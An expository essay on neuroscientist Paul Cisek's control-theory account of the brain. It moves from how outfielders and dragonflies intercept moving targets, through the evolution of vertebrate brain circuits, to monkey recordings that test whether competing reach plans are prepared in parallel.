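Cisek uses the outfielder to argue that the brain is a control system. The notes to a 2026 podcast interview with him, Giants Shoulder's *Meet the Neuroscientist Proving Scientists Got Conscious Ai WRONG*, list a segment on how an outfielder catches a ball "without doing physics". The example suits his argument because no single run is correct. In his terms, the proper input is the sight of the ball climbing at a steady speed, and the fielder runs in whatever way produces it.

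Chapman proved algebraically that a fielder can catch a ball without predicting where it will land, and Fink's experiments with altered ball flights are good evidence that players keep correcting their run while the ball is in the air. It is much less certain whether they do so without any internal model, and the objections below mostly concern that question.

### Can people see the acceleration?

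Optical acceleration cancellation seems to require fielders to detect acceleration well, which people can't do. In laboratory tests, people noticed a moving dot speeding up only when its speed changed by about a quarter of its average while they watched. In the worked example, a fielder standing still at 75 metres would not see a change of that size for almost two seconds, when half the flight is over. But fielders typically start running within about half a second.

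In 2002, Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets checked whether the ball's image had passed this threshold by the time people started running in an earlier catching experiment. It had done so in only 48 per cent of the runs. They concluded that people could not have been using acceleration to decide which way to run.

Their calculation assumed that the balls flew in parabolas. Drag makes the ball's optical speed change sooner, and including it raises the figure to 78 per cent. The figure rises further to 88 per cent if people can detect a change of a fifth instead of a quarter. Some early starts remain unexplained, though a few of those balls came down so close to the catcher that his first movement was probably a stretch rather than a run.

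*No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by showing that the rule doesn't need acceleration. When the ball is launched, its optical speed for a standing fielder is its upward speed divided by its distance. For the fielder at 90 metres that is 20/90, or 0.222 per second, the same rate that the correct run produces. So a fielder could note how fast the ball first appears to rise, then run to keep it rising at that speed. The controlled variable is then optical speed, and the reference value is the initial speed the fielder remembers.

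Taking the reading a little late makes little difference. A fielder who starts 8.5 metres from the landing point and waits for a tenth of the flight will run as if he had started about 0.9 metres further away. An inaccurate reading causes more trouble. In one of Höfer and colleagues' simulations, a reference speed about 10 per cent too low made the fielder run away from the ball for 0.8 seconds before he turned round and caught it.

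### Taking one's eye off the ball

In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays of the New York Giants turned his back on a long fly ball, ran to the centre-field fence and caught it over his shoulder. A feedback loop that depends on watching the ball can't produce this catch, because the fielder can't see the ball for part of the run. Some researchers have taken the catch as proof that good fielders look once, predict the landing point and run there.

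Fielders usually keep their eyes on the ball. In *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014) had ten women who played ball sports wear mobile eye trackers while trying to catch tennis balls fired from 20 metres away. The women called "no" as soon as they realised a ball was out of reach. The eight whose data were usable watched the ball 95.5 per cent of the time when they caught it, even when running close to top speed, and 92.9 per cent of the time before calling "no". The researchers admit that someone predicting where the ball would land might watch it too. But a fielder who already knew the landing point would be wasting effort by watching until the last tenth of a second.

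Brown University's suggestion that luck may have helped does little to explain Mays's catch. Part of the explanation could be that a fielder can look away and keep running once he has found the right speed, since the correct run for a ball without drag has a constant speed. But even this requires a small prediction, because he is relying on where he expects the ball to go while he can't see it. A fielder who turns around to run faster needs a better prediction.

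Chapman's rule also doesn't explain how a fielder can call "no" when a ball is out of reach. If the ball's optical acceleration is zero, his current run will succeed. If it isn't, he learns only that he must change his run, not whether he can run fast enough. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined whether the rule could be extended to such judgements by adding a person's top running speed and acceleration, and concluded that people don't judge catchability this way.

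### Prediction that looks like a rule of thumb

The main evidence that fielders follow Chapman's rule is that the tangent of the ball's elevation angle, as seen by the fielder, rises steadily as they run. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern in a simulated fielder that never used the rule.

Belousov and colleagues' simulated fielder has an internal model of the ball's flight. At each step it plans the rest of its run, choosing the plan that best combines ending up near the ball, staying sure of where the ball is and saving effort. It carries out only the first action, looks again, and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model predictive control. The fielder also has some human limits. Its strength and top speed are based on Usain Bolt's sprint data, it runs more slowly backwards than forwards, and it sees the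 ball less precisely away from the centre of its gaze.

For a ball that travelled 15 metres in 3 seconds and landed about 6 metres from the fielder's starting point, the tangent of the elevation angle rose at a constant rate, as Chapman's rule requires. The horizontal direction to the ball stayed constant to within 5 degrees, as Chapman suggested for sideways running. The upward and sideways angles also grew in proportion to each other, as in the linear optical trajectory theory. A researcher with only a film of this run could have taken it as evidence for any of these theories, even though the fielder was predicting throughout.

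Belousov and colleagues then sent the ball over the fielder's head, to a point about 14 metres away, too far to reach in 3 seconds by running backwards. The fielder turned away from the ball, sprinted, and turned back to watch it come down, much as Mays had done. None of the rules of thumb described this run. The fielder ran straight to the spot without looking back when its predictions were reliable and its reaction time was long compared with the ball's flight, but it kept checking the ball when its predictions were poor.

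The simulation shows that we cannot rule out an internal model from the path a person runs, but people may still not have one, since Chapman's rule explains the ordinary catch with a much simpler mechanism. The simulated fielder also planned using positions in space, and Belousov and colleagues did not explain how an eye would get these from a moving dot. This fielder is a feedback controller with a predictor inside, rather than an example of the compute-first solution, because it keeps sensing and re-planning until it reaches the ball.

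That distinction also limits what Fink's experiment can prove. The altered flights are evidence against the theory that a fielder predicts once and then runs, but much weaker evidence against the theory that he keeps updating the prediction, because he would then also respond to the change. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) makes this point about its own model, which predicts almost the same results for an experiment like Fink's as optical acceleration cancellation does.

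Their model turns angles into times and distances by adding two facts that a fielder might know, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity. The ball's distance is its true diameter, s, divided by the angle it covers in the eye, θ. Its upward speed at launch is that distance multiplied by ω, the rate at which the line of sight tilts upwards. Since a ball stays up for twice its upward speed divided by g, the time in the air is

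T = 2sω/(gθ)

A football 22 centimetres wide spans 0.0055 radians at 40 metres. If the line of sight tilts at 0.43 radians per second, T is 3.5 seconds. Similar formulas give the landing point, and the simulated fielder recalculates everything as it runs.

Gravity appears in this formula but not in Chapman's rule, so Aguado and López-Moliner changed gravity in virtual reality. Eleven people ran after footballs in gravity that was normal, 10 per cent weaker or 10 per cent stronger. Someone who assumed normal gravity when it was 10 per cent stronger would overestimate a 3.5-second flight by 0.35 seconds. In the stronger gravity, people's paths bent further away from the ball, as they would if people thought they had more time, whereas the optical rule predicted movement towards it. A simulated fielder that followed the optical rule could not reproduce these paths, even with extra adjustable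 parameters.

This is the best evidence so far that fielders use something like an internal model, but the experiment was not much like a ball game. The balls landed 3 metres from where people started, had no drag, and vanished for the last tenth of the flight, so people didn't catch them. The results were also slightly inconsistent. People's paths implied that they gave normal gravity a weight of about a fifth and the displayed gravity the rest, but their estimates of when the ball would land implied a weight for normal gravity closer to a half. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people fall back on what they know about gravity once they can't see the ball. This is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for prediction is weakest while the ball is in view.

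### Which strategy works better?

Höfer and colleagues tested which method catches more balls, not which one people use. One simulated fielder estimated positions and speeds, predicted the landing point and ran to it, updating its prediction as it ran. The other used Chapman's rule. Neither method was better in general.

The rule did better when the ball departed systematically from the predictor's assumptions, for instance when there was drag that the internal model ignored. Such an error in the model sends the predictor to the wrong place but doesn't affect the rule, which uses no model. Prediction did better when random noise disturbed the fielder's observations and movements. A predictor can use its model to smooth out noisy observations, but a fielder who estimates optical speed or acceleration by comparing successive glimpses of a noisy image will mostly be measuring the noise.

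For Höfer and colleagues, the important difference is in the inputs to the fielder's controller. A controller can predict the flight from positions and speeds but not from angles alone, because a near, low ball and a distant, high one can look the same now and then follow different paths. *No free lunch in ball catching* proves that none of the angular quantities used by the rule can support a complete predictive model of the flight. But the angles let the fielder apply the same simple correction throughout the run, while a controller that predicts the flight has to keep changing the strength of its corrections as the landing approaches.

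The researchers also had a computer learn to catch by trial and error. It searched for a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation, to turn camera input directly into the fielder's movements. It arrived at a policy equivalent to Chapman's rule without being given that rule or the physics. This answers the objection that no child works out tangents. It also shows that optimisation can lead to a rule of thumb, so people who use one have not necessarily settled for a worse method.

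### Dragonflies

A hunting dragonfly solves a similar problem with a much smaller brain. It swoops under a flying insect and seizes it in about half a second. Biologists had assumed that it approaches by holding its prey at a constant angle, as guided missiles do. That would be a feedback loop about as simple as Chapman's.

In 2014 Anthony Leonardo's group at the Janelia Research Campus put reflective markers on dragonflies and filmed them chasing either fruit flies or a bead that the researchers moved with a pulley system. According to HHMI, the medical institute that runs the campus, the dragonflies made large turns to line themselves up with the prey's path even when the prey had not changed course and a purely reactive loop would have had nothing to respond to. They also turned their heads to keep the prey's image from sweeping across the eye as their bodies turned, and did so too quickly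 to be responding to anything they had seen. Leonardo concluded that the dragonfly predicts both the motion of its prey and the effects of its own movements.

This evidence comes from insects, so it can't settle what outfielders do, but it weakens part of the appeal of Chapman's rule, the assumption that internal models are too elaborate for a fast chase. *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection And Interception* (Lin and Leonardo, 2017) describes the same steering in terms that Powers would have recognised. The dragonfly keeps the prey directly overhead, its own body in line with the prey's flight, and the prey's image on the sharpest part of its eye. When the prey strays from any of these conditions, the dragonfly manoeuvres to restore them. It uses prediction to hold the image in place while it turns, and vision to correct for the prey's unexpected movements.

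## Cisek's account of brain evolution as the extension of control

Cisek argues that feedback control describes how the whole brain works, not only how it performs tasks such as catching a ball or a fruit fly. In his account, the first nervous systems were feedback controllers, and evolution extended their control further into the world until it produced brains like ours. He doubts that a separate reasoning system ever appeared between the senses and the muscles.

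### Starting from history instead of a list

In his 2019 paper, Cisek gives examples of how badly psychologists' list of mental functions fits the brain. Activity related to decision-making appears throughout the brain. Signals for attention and intention, which belong at opposite ends of the classical sandwich, appear in the same regions and sometimes in the same cells. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether one of these regions, the posterior parietal cortex, represents what an animal attends to or what it intends to do. Cisek thinks the region helps to select between possible actions, and that the dispute comes from the list of functions.

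His alternative, phylogenetic refinement, is to build a theory of behaviour in the order in which evolution added the mechanisms. The theorist starts with the simplest ancestral behaviour and treats each later mechanism as a modification of an earlier one. Two functions count as distinct only if a single ancestral system could have split into them. "Decision-making" therefore covers more than one function, since an animal that chooses between approach and escape uses a much older circuit than one that chooses between two pieces of fruit to grasp.

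The method depends on evolution being conservative, which it can be expected to be because embryos develop in stages, and a mutation that changes an early stage usually disrupts the later ones. Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, give the example of the vertebrate retina, whose light-sensitive cells point away from the light. In early ancestors these cells faced outwards, but they ended up facing inwards when the sheet of nerve tissue folded into a tube. This did no harm to animals that were almost transparent, and later evolution couldn't turn the cells round without disrupting the rest of the eye's development. Octopuses and squid, whose nervous systems don't fold in this way, have light-sensitive cells that face outwards.

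Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, recommended learning how a mechanism works before asking how it evolved. Cisek disagrees because he thinks there is little hope of working out how the brain is organised without knowing its history. The retina partly supports both views. Nobody who assumed an optimal design would expect it to be backwards, which supports Cisek, but anatomists could see that it was backwards without knowing why, which supports Crick. Cisek's own evolutionary sequence is also most convincing where researchers have stimulated the brains of living animals and watched what happened. History seems more useful as a check on theories than as a replacement for first studying how the brain works.

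Cisek uses his account of brain evolution to check the theory that the human motor system continuously compares the costs of all possible future movements. He asks at what stage of evolution an animal could have begun to do this. He knew of nobody who had answered the question, though he doesn't claim that it has no answer.

### From chemistry to a shadow

Fossils and genetic comparisons date the branches of the evolutionary tree, but they don't show how the cells of an extinct animal were connected. Cisek infers those connections from the circuits of living species, and he calls the resulting sequence hypothetical.

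Cisek's account begins about 3.6 billion years ago with sets of chemicals that kept producing one another, followed by cells that enclosed such reactions in a membrane. When a substance runs short, the cell's chemistry makes more of it, which ends the shortage. But some substances have to come from outside, and a cell short of one can move at random by waving a flagellum. Since nutrients are patchy, a random move away from an unusually poor place will on average lead to a better one. Cisek calls control inside the membrane "physiology" and control that runs through the surroundings "behaviour".

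The shortage is what Cisek calls an impetus, a condition that motivates an action that tends to remove it. Hunger is an impetus, and so is a nearby predator. Unlike the error in Powers's loop, an impetus doesn't require a comparison with a reference value or any internal representation of the world. This lets Cisek apply the term to very simple organisms, but it also makes the idea harder to refute, because many mechanisms would fit it.

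Neurons appeared some 750 to 800 million years ago in the outer layer of small animals. When something touched the outer end of some of these early cells, their inner end contracted and pulled the body away. The animals were shaped like upside-down cups and had two nervous systems. The apical nervous system, at the top, sensed light and chemicals and released hormones. The blastoporal nervous system, around the opening at the bottom, controlled rhythmic contractions.

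Together they could switch an animal between feeding and travelling. When it was hungry and the apical system detected food, the contractions drew in water and the animal fed. Feeding reduced its hunger but also used up the food nearby. If the food ran out while the animal was still hungry, the contractions changed to a pattern that moved it elsewhere. Feeding and travelling were thus two smaller loops, one for when food was present and one for when it was absent, within a larger loop that ended the hunger.

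The evidence for this stage comes mainly from chemistry. Dopamine, which animals release in relation to food intake, promotes searching nearby in nematodes, flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates, so its role in the switch may be very old. Cisek also points out that many species alternate short bursts of local feeding with long journeys, a pattern called a Lévy walk. This is weaker evidence for the circuit, because microorganisms, which have no neurons, do it too.

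The next step was escape from shadows. The common ancestor of the chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, was a worm-like animal that lived between 635 and 540 million years ago. Cisek describes a single patch of light-sensitive cells at its front end that fired when the light dimmed. These cells excited a group further back, which started fast swimming, and the animal swam until it was out of the shadow. The amphioxus, a small filter-feeding relative of the vertebrates, still has this circuit. The pattern of which genes are active in which cells suggests that the circuit comes from the same ancestral structure as the vertebrate tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes.

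### Turning away and turning towards

A single patch of cells can detect a shadow but not which side it is on. In Cisek's account, about 540 million years ago, as predators were becoming more dangerous, the patch split in two and the halves moved to the sides of the head. Each half sent its signals mainly to the opposite side of the tectum, and each side of the tectum drove the swimming circuits on its own side. A shadow on the left therefore made the animal turn right before it swam away.

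The eyes then folded into cups and gained lenses, so that objects in different directions stimulated different cells. The tectum grew into a matching map, in which each position produced an escape suited to a threat from the corresponding direction. Later the front part of the tectum, which receives signals from the space ahead, developed an output that crossed to the other side of the body, and this one change produced approach instead of escape.

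| What the left eye sees | Side of tectum excited | Side of swimming circuits driven | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | right | right | right, away from the threat |
| Food | right | left | left, towards the food |

An animal escapes to remove a threat and approaches food to eat it, and its circuits also need a way to select between the two actions. In lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors parted from ours about 520 million years ago, a small object excites approach cells that respond to weak signals. A large object that rapidly gets bigger in the animal's view excites escape cells, which need a stronger signal.

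Stimulation studies give good evidence that the two circuits exist. Stimulating the front part of the lamprey's tectum made the animal turn towards a point in space and swim, while stimulating other parts made it swim rapidly, struggle or bend its body into a C. In rodents, stimulating the part of the tectum that receives signals from above produces defensive behaviour, and stimulating the part that receives signals from below and from the whiskers produces approach. This arrangement suits animals whose predators often come from above and whose food is near the ground. However, these experiments can't show that escape came first or that a single eye patch split in two.

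### Two predators and two worms

Suppose a fish sees two predators ahead, one 40 degrees to its left and the other 40 degrees to its right. It could escape from either one by swimming directly away from it. The average of those two directions is straight backwards, which is a good escape because the fish initially gets about 0.77 centimetres (the cosine of 40 degrees) further from both predators for each centimetre it swims.

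If two worms, each 10 centimetres away, replace the predators, the average of the two approach directions is straight ahead. After swimming 7.7 centimetres, the fish is midway between the worms, 6.4 centimetres from each. Correcting its course on the way doesn't help, because the two pulls stay equal throughout and cancel out at the midpoint, where they point in opposite directions.

So the approach circuit has to choose one worm and ignore the other. It can do this by lateral inhibition, in which groups of cells that favour different targets suppress each other. Let a and b be the activity of the groups for the left and right worms, and let A and B be the strength of their visual input. In a simple model, each group's activity fades by itself, rises with its own input and falls with the other group's activity, multiplied by a weight w:

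da/dt = −a + A − wb

db/dt = −b + B − wa

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate of change of the difference between them:

d(a − b)/dt = (w − 1)(a − b) + (A − B)

If w is below 1, the difference settles at (A − B)/(1 − w). With inputs of 10 and 9 and a weight of 0.5, the groups settle at about 7.3 and 5.3, so both still influence the fish's direction. If w is above 1, the difference keeps growing until the weaker group's activity reaches zero. With the same inputs and a weight of 2, the left group ends at 10 and the right at zero, and the fish swims to the left worm.

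Negative feedback reduces differences, but feedback control of the animal's hunger also depends on this competition, which increases them. Anatomists have found lateral inhibition in the tectum of lampreys, zebrafish and birds. Cisek's 2022 paper reports that studies of zebrafish behaviour and midbrain circuits support his predictions of averaging for escape and competition for approach.

### Food beyond the reach of the eyes

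The tectum can guide an animal to food it sees. To find food further away, early vertebrates relied on smell, which let them judge how much food a place had before eating there. Cisek's 2022 paper links this ability to the growth of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, from what had been part of the hypothalamus.

Cisek proposes that two regions of the pallium, the outer layer of the telencephalon, each took over one side of an older switch between feeding and travelling. The ventrolateral pallium combined smell, touch and sight to recognise situations such as being hungry with food ahead. It then released the tectum's approach circuits, which steered the animal towards the food. The medial pallium, which became the hippocampus, started longer journeys when the animal was hungry in an area with little food, and it learned cues such as odour trails that led to richer areas. Comparisons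 of living species support his account of the regions' anatomy, but the division of labour between them is his conjecture.

Prediction also appears early in his account. Around 500 million years ago, some cells at the back of the brain cancelled out the sensations that the animal's own movements caused. These cells developed into the cerebellum, which could learn to predict the sensory results of a movement. This helped large, fast fish become effective predators.

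Vertebrates moved onto land about 400 million years ago, and light travels much further in air than in water. Cisek and Hayden cite an estimate that the volume of space an animal could sense grew a millionfold. Distant trees and hills became useful landmarks. When modern toads use the layout of their surroundings to find water, activity in the medial pallium increases.

Cisek suggests that a neighbouring region, the dorsal pallium, began to detect affordances, which are opportunities for action that a situation offers a particular animal. One of his examples is a place to hide. As an animal approaches a gap under a rock, the bright surface above the gap moves quickly across its view, while the dark area below moves slowly. Cells that responded to this combination could signal a hiding place, and the dorsal pallium could then release the circuits for running into it.

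The dorsal pallium of turtles has only a very rough map of visual space, which looks like a serious problem for this idea. Cisek answers that the tectum already has a good map, so the dorsal pallium only needs to recognise when to use it. He predicts that cells that detect hiding places will also respond to signs of danger, such as loud noises. He knew of no experiment that had tested this, and he admits that turtles are an awkward example because they have shells.

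### Mammals in the dark and primates in the trees

Early mammals were small and active at night. Their tectum shrank, and they relied more on smell, hearing and touch, especially through their whiskers. The dorsal pallium became the neocortex, the layered sheet that covers most of the human brain. In reptiles, incoming fibres run along this region, but in mammals they enter at right angles and form columns. The neocortex could therefore expand by adding columns, without much extra wiring.

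Cisek imagines a mammal hunting for insects. Smell leads it to a fallen trunk, where it searches by touch, digs with its forelimbs and eats. He assigns each of these activities to a different part of the neocortex. If the insects run out while the animal is still hungry, it goes back to digging, and if that fails, it searches somewhere else.

The animal must choose a type of activity, such as digging or eating, and then a particular movement, such as where to dig. Cisek thinks that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain, make the first choice by strengthening one area of cortex, and that competition within that area makes the second. Researchers have tested the claim about competition by recording brain activity in monkeys as they choose between actions. This competition works like the one between the two worms, but on a map of possible movements.

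Comparisons of marsupials, egg-laying mammals and placental mammals indicate which cortical areas early mammals had, but what each area did is much less certain. The evidence of function is better for primates, because stimulating different parts of their frontal and parietal cortex produces whole actions, such as reaching, bringing a hand to the mouth or defending the face. The maps of these actions in macaques and galagos, which are small nocturnal primates, are similar enough to suggest that the arrangement dates from the first primates, about 70 million years ago.

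Those primates lived among thin branches, where every trip for food risked a fall or an encounter with a predator. Some of their descendants became active by day and developed sharp central vision. They could judge a fruit from a distance and consider another by moving only their eyes, whereas an early mammal had to run over and sniff each one. Cisek thinks this is why eye movements took on much of the role that psychologists call attention.

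### Disputed anatomy

Cisek's reconstruction depends on deciding which similarities between species are inherited. If every living branch of a family has a structure, their common ancestor probably had it too, unless the branches evolved it separately. The lamprey's pallium has maps of visual space and of the body, and stimulating part of it produces movements, much as in mammalian cortex. Cisek accepts that these similarities could have evolved separately, but thinks the detailed match in connections and chemistry makes inheritance more likely. He also notes a continuing debate over whether direct pathways from the cortex to the spinal cord were new in mammals or evolved from older pathways.

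Wessendorf and Wang (2026), in *Why is the right side of the brain responsible for the left*, question part of the wiring in Cisek's account. Cisek compares the early escape circuit to Valentino Braitenberg's "vehicles", imaginary cars that steer because their sensors connect directly to their motors. Wessendorf and Wang found no evidence of such circuits in vertebrates. They also report that lampreys and bony fish seem to have no direct connection from the tectum to the spinal cord. This weakens Cisek's account only to a limited extent, because the tectum can still reach the spinal cord through cells in the brainstem, and stimulating the tectum makes lampreys turn.

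But Wessendorf and Wang explain the crossings differently. Cisek explains each crossing by the behaviour it made possible, whereas they think that the visual pathway crossed first, and that later pathways crossed because this aligned their maps with the visual map and saved wiring. They don't claim to know why the visual pathway crossed, so Cisek's explanation of that first crossing could still be right. Fossils are unlikely to settle the question. Wessendorf and Wang mention that some early vertebrates may have had additional image-forming eyes on top of the head, but nobody can tell where the fibres from those eyes went.

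Researchers also disagree about how the cortex evolved. *The possibilities of conscious experience in light of the dual origin hypothesis*, published in January 2026, describes it as evolving in rings, with newer areas emerging inside older ones. Cisek accepts the ring-shaped layout but argues that comparisons between species show that early mammals already had all the main regions. The dispute matters to him because phylogenetic refinement depends on getting the order of events right.

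### Which part of the brain is in charge?

Cisek writes that much of the control of behaviour shifted from the midbrain to the forebrain in early mammals. Two recent papers give the older parts of the brain a larger role. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that the cortex controls behaviour indirectly, through older motor centres beneath it, and that most computational models wrongly omit these centres. *The cost of language* (November 2025) goes further, describing the midbrain and brainstem as still in control, with the cortex adding computational capacity.

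These positions are closer than they sound, because the lower levels in Powers's hierarchy of loops also do most of the detailed work. In Brain Inspired's *BI 182* (2024), the neurologist John Krakauer, who studies movement after strokes, similarly says that the human pathway from cortex to spinal cord controls "all the other controllers" as well as the muscles. Monkeys with damage to this pathway become weak and clumsy, but they don't develop the stiffness common in people after a stroke. Krakauer takes this as a sign that humans came to depend on the pathway unusually heavily. So the balance between old and new parts may differ even between monkeys and humans.

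Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, agree with Cisek that there is no clear border between thinking and the control of movement. They point out that the first visual area of a macaque's cortex is 51 per cent of the size of a human's, but later visual areas are only 14 per cent of the size. Some of those later areas also take part in working memory and in tasks with numbers, so Barton and Barrett question where vision ends and cognition begins. They also object to treating brain size as a measure of intelligence, because animals with different ways of life have enlarged different brain systems.

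In one of their examples, a baby finds a toy in one place several times and then watches someone hide it in another. Many babies still reach for the first place, but some of them reach for the right one if the experimenter stands them up or puts weights on their arms. Barton and Barrett conclude that knowing where the toy is belongs to the whole baby, including its body, and is not a representation stored in the brain. But a baby could remember the toy's location and still reach the wrong way out of habit, and a change in how its arms feel might interrupt that habit. The experiment still shows that a test of knowledge can depend heavily on movement.

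### Is thinking an extension of control?

Krakauer accepts much of what control theorists say about movement, but he rejects the idea that thinking is a refined form of it. People with locked-in syndrome can be almost completely paralysed but still compose whole books in their heads. He also asks listeners to imagine walking through their own home, or to consider whether a sofa in a shop would fit in their living room. He sees no way to do either without deliberately calling up a representation of something absent. Finding a hotel room by remembering a fire extinguisher is different, and he thinks a mouse could do something similar. But he thinks nobody has shown that any other animal can do what people do when they imagine the sofa in their living room.

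The paralysed patients spent years moving about before they lost the ability, so they show that thinking can continue without movement, not that it can develop without it. Krakauer's point about feathers is harder for Cisek to answer. The same kind of feather can keep a bird warm or help it fly, but a theory of warmth doesn't explain flight. Similarly, thinking could use brain tissue that evolved for control and still need its own theory. Krakauer complains that if thought is called a more complicated version of something simpler, the whole explanation rests on the word "complicated".

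*Navigating the Affordance Landscape* (Pezzulo and Cisek, 2016) had offered a more specific answer eight years earlier, extending the competition between actions to distant goals. An animal compares actions by their immediate results and by the new affordances they will create. Cisek's example is a monkey that wants a fruit just out of reach. It can walk closer or pull on the branch. Neither action feeds it, but either could make reaching possible.

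Suppose the fruit is worth 10 to the monkey, and effort is measured on the same scale. Walking takes 2 units of effort and has a 90 per cent chance of bringing the fruit within reach, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Pulling the branch takes 1 unit and has a 60 per cent chance, so it is worth 5. The monkey therefore walks. The value of the fruit has passed back to an earlier action, and it could pass back through longer chains, such as climbing one tree to get to another. Hunger still drives the whole sequence, which ends when the monkey eats.

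This is a reasonable account of planning if the animal can predict what its actions will make possible. It doesn't explain why someone can picture their living room without wanting to do anything there. Cisek's 2019 paper offers a partial explanation. The circuits of the medial pallium first learned about an animal's surroundings only when it was hungry and looking for food. If they later kept learning when the animal wasn't hungry, the animal could build up general knowledge of the area and use it for other purposes. That could explain how a map came to exist apart from any immediate need, but not how a person deliberately calls it up. The Psychonomic Society's commentary on the paper, *#time4action*, also found that this part of the theory needed more detailed argument.

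Cisek says that his framework describes, at best, a monkey or an ape. He thinks it unlikely that evolution redesigned the brain's whole architecture in the few million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, especially because human and other primate brains have such similar layouts. This is a good argument against a new anatomical system for thinking, but a weaker one against a new way of using the old anatomy. Cisek allows that human brains might run a step-by-step reasoning process on top of their inherited controllers, much as a computer runs a program.

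## What brain recordings show about decisions

In Cisek's account of evolution, possible actions compete inside the same circuits that carry them out. Brain recordings from monkeys and mice can help show whether this is true.

The input-computation-output model implies that an animal that could reach left or right first chooses a target and then plans the movement. *Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making* describes this order, selection before specification, as the traditional view. If it is right, brain areas that plan movements should show no plan until the animal has chosen, and then only one. If the brain instead prepares several competing actions in parallel, those areas should show several plans at once, and the competition should be resolved there rather than upstream.

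Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, favour the parallel view for most natural behaviour. An animal grasping a piece of fruit may suddenly have to run away, and it will start sooner if it has already partly prepared its escape. They accept that some human tasks are largely serial, such as answering an email, where a person reads, thinks and then types.

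### The affordance competition hypothesis

Cisek and Kalaska proposed that the brain works out how to perform several available actions while it is still choosing among them, an idea they called the affordance competition hypothesis.

Visual signals travel forward from the back of the brain through the parietal cortex to the premotor cortex, and along the way the brain converts information about objects into information about movements. Each area on this route contains cells with different preferred directions, meaning the directions of movement for which they fire most. A cup on the left and an apple on the right therefore produce two peaks of activity, one in the cells for leftward reaches and one in those for rightward reaches. Cells with similar preferred directions excite each other, which holds each peak together. Cells with different preferred directions inhibit each other, so the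 peaks compete, much as the responses to the two worms did in the fish's midbrain.

Other parts of the brain influence the competition by adding activity to one of the peaks, so no single module makes the decision. The prefrontal cortex biases the competition according to what the objects are and what they are worth, and the basal ganglia bias it partly according to expected reward. When one peak wins, the animal moves, and the same cells guide the movement. Feedback comes through the eyes, and predicted feedback comes from the cerebellum.

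The equations for the two worms give a rough idea of how strong the bias has to be. Suppose each option has its own group of cells, and each group receives an input of 10. If the inhibitory weight w is 2, the groups can balance at 3.3 each, but the balance is unstable. Adding 1 to the left group's input drives the left to 11 and the right to zero. If w is 0.5, the groups settle at 6.7 each, and the left group's input must rise to at least 20 to silence the right. So in this simple model, two options can coexist for long only if the inhibition is fairly weak, and a clean choice then requires a strong bias or a rise in the inhibition.

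The hypothesis also offers an explanation for why many cells in movement areas seem to signal a stimulus at first and a movement a moment later, which had puzzled physiologists. Cisek and Kalaska suggest that these cells signal possible movements all along, and that only the number of candidate movements changes.

### Two targets for one reach

The best-known evidence comes from Cisek and Kalaska's *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005). They recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd), an area of the frontal lobe that helps to plan reaches. A monkey saw two possible targets on opposite sides of a screen, and then the targets vanished. After a delay, a colour cue indicated the correct target, and the monkey had to wait for a further signal before reaching.

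Of the cells that responded during the task and had a preferred direction, 43 per cent fired if either target lay near that direction. The cells' combined activity had two peaks, one for each possible reach, and both lasted through the delay. After the colour cue, the peak for the correct target grew and the other shrank. When the monkey chose the wrong target, the activity predicted that choice. PMd cells responded to the two locations about 70 milliseconds after the targets appeared, but took 110 to 130 milliseconds to begin predicting a choice.

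The monkey prepared both reaches before the colour cue, although it could have kept the two locations in a general-purpose memory and planned nothing until then, as the serial view would suggest. Similarly, when a monkey sees a target but doesn't yet know whether to look at it or reach for it, cells become active in one parietal area for eye movements and another for reaches. Activity in one of these areas becomes stronger once the monkey knows which movement to make.

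An earlier experiment by Crammond and Kalaska makes it less likely that the two peaks in PMd represent two things the monkey has seen and have little to do with reaching. After a monkey made a mistake, the same target appeared again on the next trial, and the monkey had learned to expect this. Cells that normally fired in a burst when the target appeared did not respond to it on these repeat trials, while others were already active before it appeared. The target looked the same, but the monkey learned nothing new from it about what to do.

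The objection is stronger in humans. *Differential Recruitment of Parietal Cortex during Spatial and Non-spatial Reach Planning* reports that people's brain activity while they waited to learn which target to reach for differed in kind, not just in strength, from their activity while they planned a known reach. It suggests that if the brain held two things in parallel, they were probably the positions of the targets. But scalp electrodes and scanners pool the activity of very many cells, so they are poorly suited to detecting two overlapping plans.

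### One plan at a time

Cisek and Kalaska averaged their recordings over many trials. If a monkey planned a left reach on half the trials and a right reach on the other half, the average would show two peaks although no single trial had both. To rule this out, Cisek and Kalaska included a check for random guessing. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, found that the check fails if the monkey has a favourite target.

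Suppose a monkey starts by planning to reach right whenever it must choose between left and right. A cell for rightward reaches then fires early in every such trial, even when the cue later points left. An experimenter who sorts the trials by the correct answer will see the cell firing before both left and right reaches, and may conclude that the monkey was preparing both at once. Dekleva and colleagues simulated such a monkey. An analysis of the simulated data indicated two simultaneous plans, although each trial contained only one.

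To avoid averaging across trials, Dekleva and colleagues implanted grids of 96 electrodes in two monkeys and recorded between 108 and 154 neurons at once, enough to estimate a monkey's plan from moment to moment in a single trial. Each session mixed one-target and two-target trials in random order. The researchers used the one-target trials to learn what neural activity looks like when a monkey plans a reach in each direction, then measured how closely the activity in two-target trials resembled each of the two relevant plans. They also simulated the results they would expect if the monkeys were planning two reaches.

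| Share of activity that resembled two plans | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| One-target trials | 3% | 1% |
| Two-target trials | 6% | 3% |
| Simulated double plans | 84% | 87% |

When Dekleva and colleagues averaged their own data as Cisek and Kalaska had, they also found two peaks. This is a serious problem for the 2005 result because the averages would look much the same whether the monkeys held two plans or one.

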